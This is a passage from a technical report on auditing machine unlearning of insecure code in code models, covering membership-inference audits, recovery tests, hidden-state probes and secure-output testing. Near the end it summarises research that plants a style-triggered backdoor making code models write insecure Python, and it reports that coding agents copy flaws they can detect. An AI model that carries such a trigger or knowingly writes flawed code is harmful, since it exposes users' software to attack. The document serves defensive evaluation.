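In the earlier example of a 600-token file with 15 tokens in its flawed line, unlearning the whole file would apply 97.5% of the training signal to code that is also in the repaired file. The model would get worse at predicting both versions, and much of the damage would be to its predictions of ordinary syntax. For example, if a closing bracket has a probability of 0.99, PROD would remove the bracket and train the model on alternatives that are almost certainly wrong.

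The results for PROD support this concern. Jiang and colleagues found that coding ability fell more when the forgotten code was longer, and most when it consisted of whole copyrighted files. Their tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. No one appears to have published an experiment that unlearns the same insecure functions both by line and by file.

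Limiting the update to the flawed lines should do less damage, but the model may generalize too broadly. If it is trained against the plus sign in many database queries, it may also avoid joining strings in log messages, where this is often harmless. The retain set should therefore include the repaired functions and safe uses of the same tokens.

A missing check has no flawed tokens to unlearn. With PROD, a developer could instead target the first token after the gap, which would shift probability to the model's other candidates for that position. This would encourage the missing check only if it was already a likely candidate. It could also make the model insert needless checks elsewhere.

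UNBIND has a different problem with flawed/fixed pairs. The model's input and activations are identical until the two versions diverge, so the detector cannot distinguish which version the model is about to write. The steering would have to make the flawed token less likely without also suppressing the fix, but the direction v comes only from the forgotten code.

Whether to unlearn only the flawed lines or the whole file depends on what the developer has promised to remove. If the aim is to stop the model from writing a flaw, the flawed lines are the better target. If a repository's owner wants a file's influence removed, unlearning only 15 of its 600 tokens leaves the rest largely untouched, and a membership test on the whole file could give almost the same score as before.

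## Measuring whether the unlearned code still leaves a trace

After unlearning, a developer can measure the model's loss on the forget set again and compare it with the loss of a model retrained without that set. On its own, a low loss may only mean that the code is common.

### The steps of an audit

The audit has to begin before the unlearning does:

1. Set aside held-out code, meaning insecure functions that the model never trained on. They should match the forget set in age, language, length, project and type of flaw.
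2. Score every function in the forget set on the original model, the unlearned model, and several retrained models or a substitute for them.
3. Score the held-out code on the same models.
4. For each forgotten function, calculate how far its score on the unlearned model lies from its scores on the retrained models.
5. Report these distances function by function, along with the share of held-out functions that the same test flags.

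The original model's scores show whether the test can separate the forget set from held-out code before unlearning. If it can't, failing to separate them afterwards is not evidence that unlearning worked. The held-out scores show whether unlearning also changed the model's predictions for code it was not meant to affect. The tester needs raw outputs and identical settings throughout, since noise added to the outputs can hide a trace without removing it.

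The tester should compute both the loss on the whole function and the paired comparison of flawed and fixed lines, because a function's loss can rise when its names and comments become less likely, even if the flawed line stays as likely as before.

### Why the highest possible loss is the wrong target

In a made-up example, a snippet has a loss of 0.8 before unlearning and 2.6 afterwards. The developer also trains several models without the snippet, and their losses on it average 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

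| Model | Loss | Typical probability per token | Distance from the retrained average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 standard deviations too low |
| Retrained | 1.7 | 18% | – |
| Unlearned | 2.6 | 7% | 4.5 standard deviations too high |

The unlearned model's loss on the snippet is exactly as far above the retrained average as the original model's was below it. A tester who checks only for a low loss would conclude that the unlearning worked, but one who knows what loss to expect would notice that it is unusually high and could infer that someone had unlearned the snippet. Over-unlearning therefore leaves the snippet as easy to detect as it was after the original training. It also damages what the model learned from similar code.

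The tester needs several retrained models to estimate the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of 0.2 were known exactly and the losses followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100,000 retrainings. If the estimate came from only five models, chance would produce one in about 1.5% of retrainings. With a single retrained model, the tester can't calculate a standard deviation, but can get a rough scale from how much the retrained and unlearned models' losses differ on held-out functions.

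*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows how often unlearning methods overshoot. It compares eight of them on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. The paper's forgetting score rises as a model shows less knowledge of the forget set, and its privacy score combines four membership tests.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 |
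| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 |

GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, had nearly the highest possible forgetting score and the worst privacy score. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model on both. IdkNLL forgot too little and scored badly on privacy. A developer who chose a method by forgetting score alone would pick GradDiff, whose results differ most from the retrained model's.

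### PrivLeak and what an average can hide

PrivLeak, which the unlearning benchmark MUSE introduced, applies the retrained-model standard to a whole forget set:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Each AUC measures how well a membership score separates the forget set from held-out code for the named model. If a higher score suggests membership, a positive PrivLeak means the model unlearned too little, a negative value means it unlearned too much, and zero means its AUC matches that of the retrained model. Published values can have the opposite sign if their AUC treats higher loss as evidence of membership. The original model's PrivLeak should be positive under the convention used here, so calculating it is a simple way to check the sign.

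Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.52. PrivLeak is then +50% for an original model with an AUC of 0.78, +15% for an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.60, and −62% for an over-unlearned model with an AUC of 0.20.

The retrained model's AUC need not be 0.5. If the forget set contains older or more conventional code than the held-out set, a retrained model might have an AUC of 0.6 without being trained on either. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5 would then have a PrivLeak of −17%, even though that AUC would seem to indicate perfect forgetting.

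PrivLeak can also be zero when unlearning has failed on every sample. If half of the forgotten functions still score above all the held-out code, and over-unlearning pushes the other half below all of it, the AUC is exactly 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is zero, yet a tester could identify every forgotten function by its extreme score. An audit therefore needs results for individual functions as well as the overall score.

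### U-LiRA: a separate test for each sample

U-LiRA adapts the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to unlearning by simulating what the unlearning method does to one particular sample. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, set it out as follows:

1. Draw a training set that contains the sample, and train a shadow model on it.
2. Apply the unlearning method to the sample and record the resulting model's score for it.
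3. Train another model on the same data without the sample, and record that model's score.
4. Repeat many times, and fit a normal distribution to each of the two groups of scores.
5. Score the sample on the model under audit.
6. Calculate which distribution fits that score better.

If the two distributions give the observed score likelihoods of L_unlearned and L_retrained, the estimated probability that the model trained on the sample and then unlearned it is

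p = L_unlearned / (L_unlearned + L_retrained)

This treats the two histories as equally likely beforehand. Perfect unlearning would make the distributions identical, so p would always be 0.5.

In the earlier example, suppose that the shadow models have an average loss of 2.5 on the snippet after unlearning, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The observed loss of 2.6 is well within that distribution and far outside the one for retrained models, so p is above 0.999. U-LiRA detects over-unlearning as easily as incomplete unlearning because it tests for whatever effect the unlearning method usually has.

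Hayes and colleagues tested this on 256 small image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 images. For each classifier, they ran the unlearning method on 40 different forget sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. Every image they audited had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

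For comparison, they used a simple attack that applies one rule to all images. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who ran only that attack might conclude that the model had forgotten the images. U-LiRA nearly always did better, even though the simple attack had the advantage of learning from labelled outputs of the model being tested. The researchers report a similar difference on PaLM 2, a language model.

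Unlearning also made some forgotten images harder to detect and others easier. With two leading methods, more than half of the training images the model was supposed to retain became easier to detect too. Hayes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model unlearning some examples faster than others, so no single stopping point suits them all. The same would probably happen with a forget set that mixed ordinary queries built by joining strings with functions containing many unusual constants.

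### Choosing samples that the model could not have guessed

A poor unlearning method can still pass U-LiRA if the audited samples were easy to predict even without training on them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, call this "false memory", because the original model behaves as if it had trained on text outside its training data. Their version, U-LiRA+, adds deliberately mislabeled samples to the training data, unlearns half of the audited samples and tests whether those can be identified. A model is unlikely to predict a wrong label unless it trained on it, so these samples give a clear signal before unlearning.

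Du and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters, to guess a writer's age or income group from synthetic online comments. In one test of unlearning by gradient ascent, the share of samples that U-LiRA could detect fell from 21.01% to 1.63%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the mislabelled samples, U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23% after unlearning, but exact retraining did remove the trace.

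The code used to train a completion model has no labels to reverse, so a developer could insert insecure functions with randomly generated names and constants before training, and later unlearn half of them. This would test the unlearning method under hard conditions, but it would not show whether the method worked on a particular old function, which may be much more predictable than the inserted ones and respond differently to unlearning.

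RULI, from *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), measures both how completely the unlearning method removed each sample's influence (efficacy) and how well an attacker can infer that the sample was in the training data (privacy risk). These can differ for insecure code. If a query is so common that the original and retrained models give it the same loss, an attacker learns nothing from it even if the unlearning method did nothing. Low privacy risk therefore doesn't show that the method worked. On images and text, RULI had higher attack success than earlier audits, which suggests that those audits had underestimated the risk.

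### SMI: estimating how much of the forget set looks unseen

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed membership attack does not prove forgetting. An attacker usually learns the difference between members and non-members, but unlearned samples may resemble neither group, so the attacker's rule may not apply to them. Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), needs no shadow models:

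1. Run the audited model on known members, known non-members and the forget set, and record its internal features for each.
2. Treat the forget set's features as a mixture of the other two groups.
3. Find the proportion ρ that makes the mixture fit best.
4. Resample the forget set many times to see how much ρ varies.

The assumption in step 2 is

F_forget ≈ (1 − ρ) · F_members + ρ · F_non-members, with ρ between 0 and 1

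A value of 0 means the forget set still looks like training data, and 1 means it looks unseen. The basic version matches the averages and covariances of the features. A variant called SMI-M compares the whole distributions with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are.

Sun and colleagues tested SMI only on image classifiers. The table gives SMI-M's estimates for one classifier after it unlearned 5% of the CIFAR-100 images.

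| Method | Estimated share forgotten |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 90% |
| SCRUB | 76% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other data | 63% |
| Fisher | 33% |

The correct estimate for a retrained model is 100%, but SMI-M's estimates ranged from 90% to 94% in all the reported tests, and RULI's ranged from 73% to 90%. A tester should therefore compare an unlearned model's estimate with a retrained model's estimate rather than with 100%.

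Once the features were available, one run of SMI-M took about four seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes. SMI needs around 200 forgotten samples for a stable estimate, though, so it can assess a forget set as a whole but cannot confirm that a single function was unlearned.

SMI-M has two more serious weaknesses. It depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. With a quarter of the recommended bandwidth, its estimate for the retrained model in the table fell from 90% to 24%. The mixture assumption also conflicts with the argument for SMI, since samples that resemble neither group cannot be a blend of the two. For example, if loss were the only feature and the method compared simple averages, average losses of 0.8 for members, 1.7 for non-members and 2.6 for the forget set would give a ρ of 2. Because the formula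 limits ρ to 1, the result would indicate complete forgetting even though the model had badly over-unlearned the set.

### What a comparison of the two versions reveals

Someone with access to the model both before and after unlearning can look for samples whose scores changed. This detects successful unlearning too, so a large change between versions is not evidence that unlearning failed. Du and colleagues flagged the texts whose loss changed the most. In a test with 64 audited texts, they identified more than 27 correctly for one mistake when the developer had retrained the model exactly, but fewer than five after gradient ascent.

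*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-UMIA, an attack that sorts samples into forgotten, retained and unseen. The attacker trains a shadow model, unlearns part of its training data, and records the probability the model gives to each sample's correct label before and after unlearning. The attacker then trains a small neural network to classify samples into the three groups using these two probabilities, or their sum and difference. The probability typically starts high and falls for a forgotten sample, stays high for a retained one, and stays low for an unseen one.

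TC-UMIA's overall F1 score, which here equals the share of correct answers, ranged from 56.9% to 95.6% on one type of image classifier, compared with about 33% for guessing. Against exact retraining, it scored 59.3%, 80.0% and 92.5% on three image collections. Fu and colleagues also tested it on short texts.

The paper concludes that unlearning exposes the retained data as well. On one image collection, an older attack identified 72% of retained samples as members of the training set before retraining, and 83% or 86% afterwards, depending on which of the paper's two tables is right. These figures cover only retained samples, so they would also rise if the attack had become more likely to label any sample a member. Without the matching false positive rates, they are weak evidence for the conclusion.

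If a developer releases an unlearned code model and keeps the old version available, outsiders with a list of candidate functions may be able to tell which ones were unlearned. The risk is greater if they have both sets of weights. Du and colleagues reconstructed about 80% of the words of a single unlearned text from the change in one model's weights, though they recovered far less from another model. They assumed that the attacker knew the unlearning method. An attacker might recover part of a hard-coded password in the same way.

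### FUMA: finding the unlearned sample from one model

Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA) are attempts to identify unlearned data without using the original model. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) built 258 unlearned models and identified forgotten samples with up to 99% accuracy. That accuracy depends almost entirely on access to the weights.

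For the main test in *FUMA* (the researchers' own version of the paper), Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn one question and its answer, about either a fictional author or a public figure. The attacker had to pick the unlearned question out of five without seeing its answer. The table shows results for 101 models, with all five questions drawn from the full collection.

| What the attacker used | Correct first choice |
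|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| The model's answers, which GPT-4 judged | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Gradient in the added weights compared with the rest | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly each weight would affect the loss on a question. Unlearning appears to leave a sharp bump in the loss around the forgotten question, which raises the gradient there even if the loss itself looks ordinary. Among 1,000 candidates, the best attack found the right question 98% of the time, while the loss attack never found it.

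The 99% also depends on how the developer did the unlearning. Mou and colleagues changed only LoRA weights, a small set of weights added alongside the original ones, so the attacker knew where the changes were. When the attack used gradients from only the other weights, it reached 32.7%. They expect the attack to work after full fine-tuning too, but didn't test this. They also ran 600 passes over a single question, because the model still gave the original answer after fewer. A method that makes smaller changes to many functions at once might leave a different trace.

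Loss can still be useful in an audit despite its near-random results in this test. The attacker had neither the full text nor a reference for what the loss should be. Adding the original model as a reference raised the success rate from about 20% to 49%, and an auditor with retrained models has a better reference than the original model.

### Which measures are reliable

Dorna and colleagues tested the measures themselves as well as the unlearning methods. They trained 30 models with facts about the fictional authors and 30 without. A measure is "faithful" if it separates these two groups, scored by AUC. They then compressed unlearned models to 4-bit weights or briefly trained them on the forget set again. A measure is "robust" if its result holds after compression and if, during retraining, the forgotten knowledge does not return faster than a model that never had it would learn it. The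 overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which is low if either is low.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Membership test, zlib | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Membership test, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Membership test, loss | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
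| Membership test, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength measures how little of a text the model needs to complete the rest exactly. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that match the model's top prediction.

The loss and Min-K% tests are among the most faithful of the twelve measures in the study, so a high membership score after unlearning is good evidence that the knowledge remains. A low score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the score may rise later. The faithfulness figures describe how well a measure distinguishes whole models using 400 examples, so they are little help in judging a single function. A sensible audit would report loss or Min-K% together with extraction strength, and would repeat both on any compressed version planned for release.

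All of this evidence comes from outside code:

| Study | Data |
|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues (U-LiRA) | Images, with further tests on a language model |
| Du and colleagues (U-LiRA+) | Short synthetic comments |
| *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (RULI) | Images and text |
| Sun and colleagues (SMI) | Images only |
| Fu and colleagues (TC-UMIA) | Images and short texts |
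| Deepak and colleagues (FUMA) | Questions about real and fictional people |
| Dorna and colleagues (OpenUnlearning) | Questions about fictional authors |

The UNBIND experiments compared unlearned code models with retrained ones, but not on code chosen for its security flaws. The same comparison should work for insecure code, but the error rates may differ from those in these studies.

### Selecting and auditing with the same attack

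If a developer uses the same membership attack to choose the forget set and to check the result, the scores will probably fall even if the unlearning had no effect.

One reason is regression to the mean. A function can score high partly because of chance features of one training run or one set of sampled completions. Choosing the highest scores favors functions that benefited from chance, and that benefit does not carry over to a new measurement. Suppose a developer scores many functions and selects the top 5%, which in a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If scores from a second model, also without unlearning, have a correlation of 0.7 with the first scores, the same functions will average only 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, and about 60% of them will fall below the original cutoff.

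Recomputing the loss on unchanged weights gives the same number. But unlearning changes the weights, and any further training on unrelated code might affect the loss in a similar way.

Training can also lower the membership score without removing what the model learned from the code. Gotcha, which was used to select the GPT-J checkpoint's 452 examples, relies largely on the model's completions, and a PURGE reward for generated text would directly change those completions. In the earlier test on famous people, PURGE changed the model's answers but barely changed its loss-based membership score. Gotcha's score could therefore improve greatly on code whose token probabilities had barely changed.

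A random split controls for regression to the mean. The developer selects the candidates with Gotcha, unlearns a random half, and continues training a copy of the original model for the same number of steps on the retain set alone. With 452 examples, each half would have 226. Both halves went through the same selection, so luck should affect them equally. If the unlearned half's scores change more than the other half's, and more than they do in the copy, the difference comes from unlearning. The developer should also measure the change with a score not used in selection or training, such as the paired log-probability of the flawed and fixed lines. The split can show that unlearning had an effect but not whether the effect was the right size, so the final test is still agreement with a retrained model.

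If a search of the training corpus can identify Gotcha's false positives, the developer should report them separately, because unlearning succeeds on those functions if it causes no lasting change in loss.

### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a large code model even once may take too much compute, and U-LiRA requires many models. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the compute needed for the strongest membership attacks as prohibitive. Dorna and colleagues avoided tuning unlearning methods on privacy scores because doing so requires both retrained models and suitable held-out data.

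Among good substitutes for full retraining, repeating only part of the training takes the least compute. If the insecure code entered during fine-tuning, the developer can fine-tune the same base model again without it. If it entered late in pretraining, the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved before that point and leave the code out. Either approach removes only the influence of copies seen after the starting point, so the developer must also check that the earlier data contained none.

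A developer could test the unlearning method on smaller models by training dozens of them with and without a set of inserted functions, running U-LiRA, and rejecting the method if it leaves clear traces. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a method tuned on a small model may remove too much or too little from a large one.

Methods that avoid retraining altogether are less accurate. Wang and colleagues' method, IAM, interpolates between models to estimate how completely a model has forgotten each sample. Sun and colleagues, who developed a competing method, applied IAM to fully retrained image classifiers. It classified between 41% and 89% of the samples as forgotten, although the correct figure was always 100%. SMI was more accurate, but its bandwidth problem makes it risky to use on code without first checking it against at least one retrained model.

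Held-out functions can also stand in for the missing retrained scores, but less precisely, because losses usually vary much more between functions than between retrainings. In the earlier example, suppose the losses of matched held-out functions on the unlearned model average 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The snippet's loss of 2.6 is then only 1.5 standard deviations too high, which is not enough to conclude anything about that snippet. If 50 forgotten functions also averaged 2.6, the excess of 0.9 would be more than ten times its standard error of 0.085, and the developer could conclude that the method had over-unlearned the group. That conclusion holds only if the two sets of functions would have had similar losses without training on either, as they should if the developer chose at random which functions to hold out.

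## Testing for recoverable code and insecure output

If an unlearned model gives a forgotten function the same loss as a retrained model, a membership test has nothing left to detect. Someone might still extract the function by other means, and the model might still write the function's flaw into new code. A tester needs separate tests for these two possibilities.

### Recovering what a model was supposed to forget

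In a recovery test, the tester tries to obtain the material the model was meant to forget, using prompts, further training or the model's internals. Most published tests concern facts or private data. Their designs can also be used for code, though their success rates may not carry over.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts alone could recover what a model had been made to forget. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the fictional authors in TOFU, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. They asked 40 questions about those two in eight styles, such as role play and multiple choice, while a second model reworded prompts that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Microsoft Research presented the study to a wider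 audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

| Method | Similarity to a model that never saw the authors (1 is best) | PrivLeak (0 is best) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly on the two standard measures, one of which is based on membership inference, but its recovery rate was only 13 percentage points below that of a model with no unlearning.

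The study gives no recovery rate for a retrained model, so it is unclear how many of these answers came from memory. In its main example of a recovery, the model's answer is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model never trained on the author could guess. The judge also made mistakes. A person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven, and in two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer that the model made up as a leak.

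Random data avoids the problem of guessing. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 people, then unlearned some of this data. After one form of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but researchers with full access to the model still recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes. Unlearning had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out from the alternatives, which is another way over-unlearning can reveal what a developer tried to remove.

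A failed recovery attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Compressing a model's weights can recover unlearned general knowledge, but it recovered few of these postcodes. A tester who tried only compression would have wrongly concluded that the postcodes were gone. Methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as UNBIND, do not remove the information.

The closest equivalents in code are randomly generated keys and passwords. For the function that joins `name` to a query, a tester would also need to try to recover it from a retrained model, because any competent code model could produce something similar.

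Further training can also test whether forgotten material is recoverable. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that could not be deduced from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A tester could do the same with insecure code by training the unlearned model on half of the forgotten functions and trying to recover the other half. The tester should do the same with a model retrained from scratch without any of those functions, since training on similar functions could improve its completions too.

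### Traces in the hidden states

A model represents its input at each layer as a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Its last step turns the final hidden state h into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W·h + b

where W and b are fixed weights. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. If a change to h in some direction raises every score equally, information stored in that direction has no effect on the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use this to prove that a model's hidden states can contain any amount of information about forgotten material while its output reveals none. A membership score based on token probabilities would miss that information too.

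The proof shows only that this can happen, so the researchers tested whether it does. They trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. They recovered substantial forgotten content from models that seemed to have unlearned it. The content came from TOFU, the news and books in MUSE, and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. When asked what year an event took place, one model output 2004, but the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer.

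Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, which test what a model knows about attacks, not what code it writes. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures. Some unlearned models did little better than chance when choosing a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

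Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure how much information remains. They trained simple classifiers on hidden states to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. The classifiers succeeded after all the major unlearning methods the researchers tested on TOFU and MUSE. The audit then divides the information about membership in the original model's hidden states into two parts:

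information in original = information only in original + information shared with unlearned model

The researchers call the information found only in the original model "unlearned knowledge" and the information found in both models "residual knowledge". In an invented example, if the original model's hidden states contain 0.80 bits of information about membership and 0.45 of those bits are also in the unlearned model, unlearning has removed 0.35 bits.

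Residual knowledge correlated with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the forgotten text, so it is worth measuring. However, some of it may not come from memorization. If every forgotten function contains a database query and the comparison functions do not, any code model's hidden states will separate the two groups. In the invented example, a retrained model might share 0.40 bits with the original for this reason, leaving only 0.05 of the 0.45 as evidence of failed unlearning. The audit therefore needs well-matched held-out code and a retrained model, just as a membership test does.

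### Code that does the same thing in different words

A model can also reproduce what a function does without repeating its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorization, and it is the most direct evidence on recovery from code models. They count a function as functionally memorized if it meets three conditions:

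1. The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
2. The two texts have little in common, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
3. A reference model with less exposure to the function does not produce an equivalent version.

The third condition excludes functions that any good model would write. As reference models, the researchers used versions of the same models from before training on the data in question. They prompted each model with a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the completions on about ten inputs and compared return values, errors and changes to files.

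Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The researchers selected functions with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules, so these rates do not apply to code in general. The later training may also have made the models better at coding than their reference models, in which case some of the matches reflect general coding ability rather than memorization.

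For the largest model, comparing text missed 92.2% of the functions that the researchers found by running the code. Of the functions that matched in text, 66.9% behaved differently from the original. A text-based audit of an unlearned model could therefore miss a function that the model had rewritten with new names and a different structure.

Running the code took between two and five minutes per function on average, so the researchers also tried asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. The best version found 68% of the true matches at a false positive rate of 1%. True matches made up only about 2% of that dataset, so roughly 58% of the matches it flagged would be correct. This method could narrow a long list before a tester runs the code.

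This method needs a change before it can test for insecure code. If nine of the ten inputs to the database function are ordinary names and one is an attack, a version with a parameterised query behaves like the original on the nine names. Its similarity is 90%, so it counts as a reproduction even though it lacks the flaw. A tester should score the attack inputs separately and require the model's version to fail on them as the original does.

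### Measuring whether the model still writes the flaw

To find out whether a model writes a type of flaw, a tester has to give it new tasks. The web application tests in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) are a good starting point. Each task comes with functional tests and a set of attacks, each targeting one CWE type. A program succeeds only if it passes every functional test and withstands every attack. The researchers checked their modified tests by running them on deliberately insecure programs and on repaired ones.

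Adapted to an unlearning audit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write a fixed set of tasks for each CWE type. Each task should have both a safe and an unsafe solution, and the prompt should not mention security.
2. Give the same tasks to the original, unlearned and retrained models, with the same surrounding code and decoding settings, and collect many completions.
3. Run the functional tests and count the programs that fail as broken.
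4. Check the working programs with a static analyser and, where possible, with attack inputs.
5. Have someone read a random sample of the programs, including some with no warnings.
6. Report how many completions are working and secure, working and insecure, or broken.

The next table shows why step 3 matters, with invented results for 400 completions from each model.

| | Original model | Unlearned model |
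|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 240 | 120 |
| Working and insecure | 80 | 40 |
| Broken | 80 | 240 |

The unlearned model writes half as many insecure programs, but only because it writes fewer working programs. A quarter of the working programs are insecure in both columns, so unlearning has not made the model's working code more secure.

The manual check is necessary because static analysers miss flaws. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that rewrote insecure code so that Bandit, CodeQL and other analysers did not detect it. A model could also learn to write insecure code that analysers miss if its training rewarded code without warnings. If Bandit supplied the reward during unlearning, as it may have for the GPT-J checkpoint, the tester should rely on a different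 analyser or on attack inputs.

The test also needs many completions. If the original model writes a flaw in 17% of attempts and the unlearned model in 10%, a tester needs about 370 completions from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. This figure assumes that completions are independent. Completions for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so adding tasks is better than drawing more completions for the same few.

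### Training on a flaw without writing it

A model can be trained on insecure code and still rarely write it. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tried to make code models write insecure Python whenever a prompt followed a particular formatting style. In early experiments, they fine-tuned models on insecure code from open-source projects and found this ineffective. They attribute this to the low quality of the code and the wide variety of things it did.

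The attack worked after the researchers generated their own training data, about 120,000 scripts built around five CWE types. They trained on 13,638 to 32,706 examples of each type. When the prompt had the chosen style, one model wrote code with improper input validation (CWE-20) 95% of the time.

"Ineffective" here means that fine-tuning on ordinary insecure code did not make the model produce the flaws reliably enough for an attack, though it may have had a small effect. If fine-tuning on a whole collection of such code has little effect on output, one function among millions of files is unlikely to have a measurable effect. A low rate of insecure output is therefore not evidence that unlearning removed a particular function.

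### Writing a flaw without training on it

A model can also copy a flaw from code it is reading. Sun and colleagues studied this in coding agents, models that can search a repository, edit its files and run programs. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of other code in the repository.

In the web tasks, three agents had to build a new application in a project that already contained finished applications it did not depend on. Insecure existing applications reduced the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with an otherwise empty project, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

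The effect was much larger in 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where five agents had to fill in a missing piece of code. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

The two averages are not directly comparable. The C and C++ experiment had no neutral version, so its gap includes both the harm from insecure code and the benefit of secure code. The equivalent gap in the web tasks was 7.8 points. The researchers also chose C and C++ tasks for which the project contained similar code, so the effect may be smaller in typical work. A C or C++ solution counted as secure if the project compiled and one known attack input did not trigger the flaw, so some solutions may have avoided the flaw by not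 doing the task properly.

Even so, the results are strong evidence that the surrounding code affects security, because the tasks were otherwise identical. When asked to explain their insecure solutions, the agents cited following other code in the project in 76.5% of cases. In separate reviews, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they often wrote flaws that they were able to detect. A warning not to copy bugs reduced but did not eliminate the effect in the C and C++ tasks.

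An unlearned model may build a query by joining strings because the code in the prompt does, even if no influence of the forgotten function remains. A tester should run each task with no related code in the prompt, with secure code, and with insecure code. If the unlearned model writes more flaws than a retrained model even without related code, copying from the prompt cannot explain the difference.

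### Looking for flaws that recur

Yan and colleagues developed CodeScan to look for signs that someone has deliberately trained a model to write a security flaw. Their paper's title calls it "vulnerability-oriented", meaning that each scan looks for a chosen type of flaw. CodeScan is not a membership test, so the title doesn't show what the same phrase means on the GPT-J model card.

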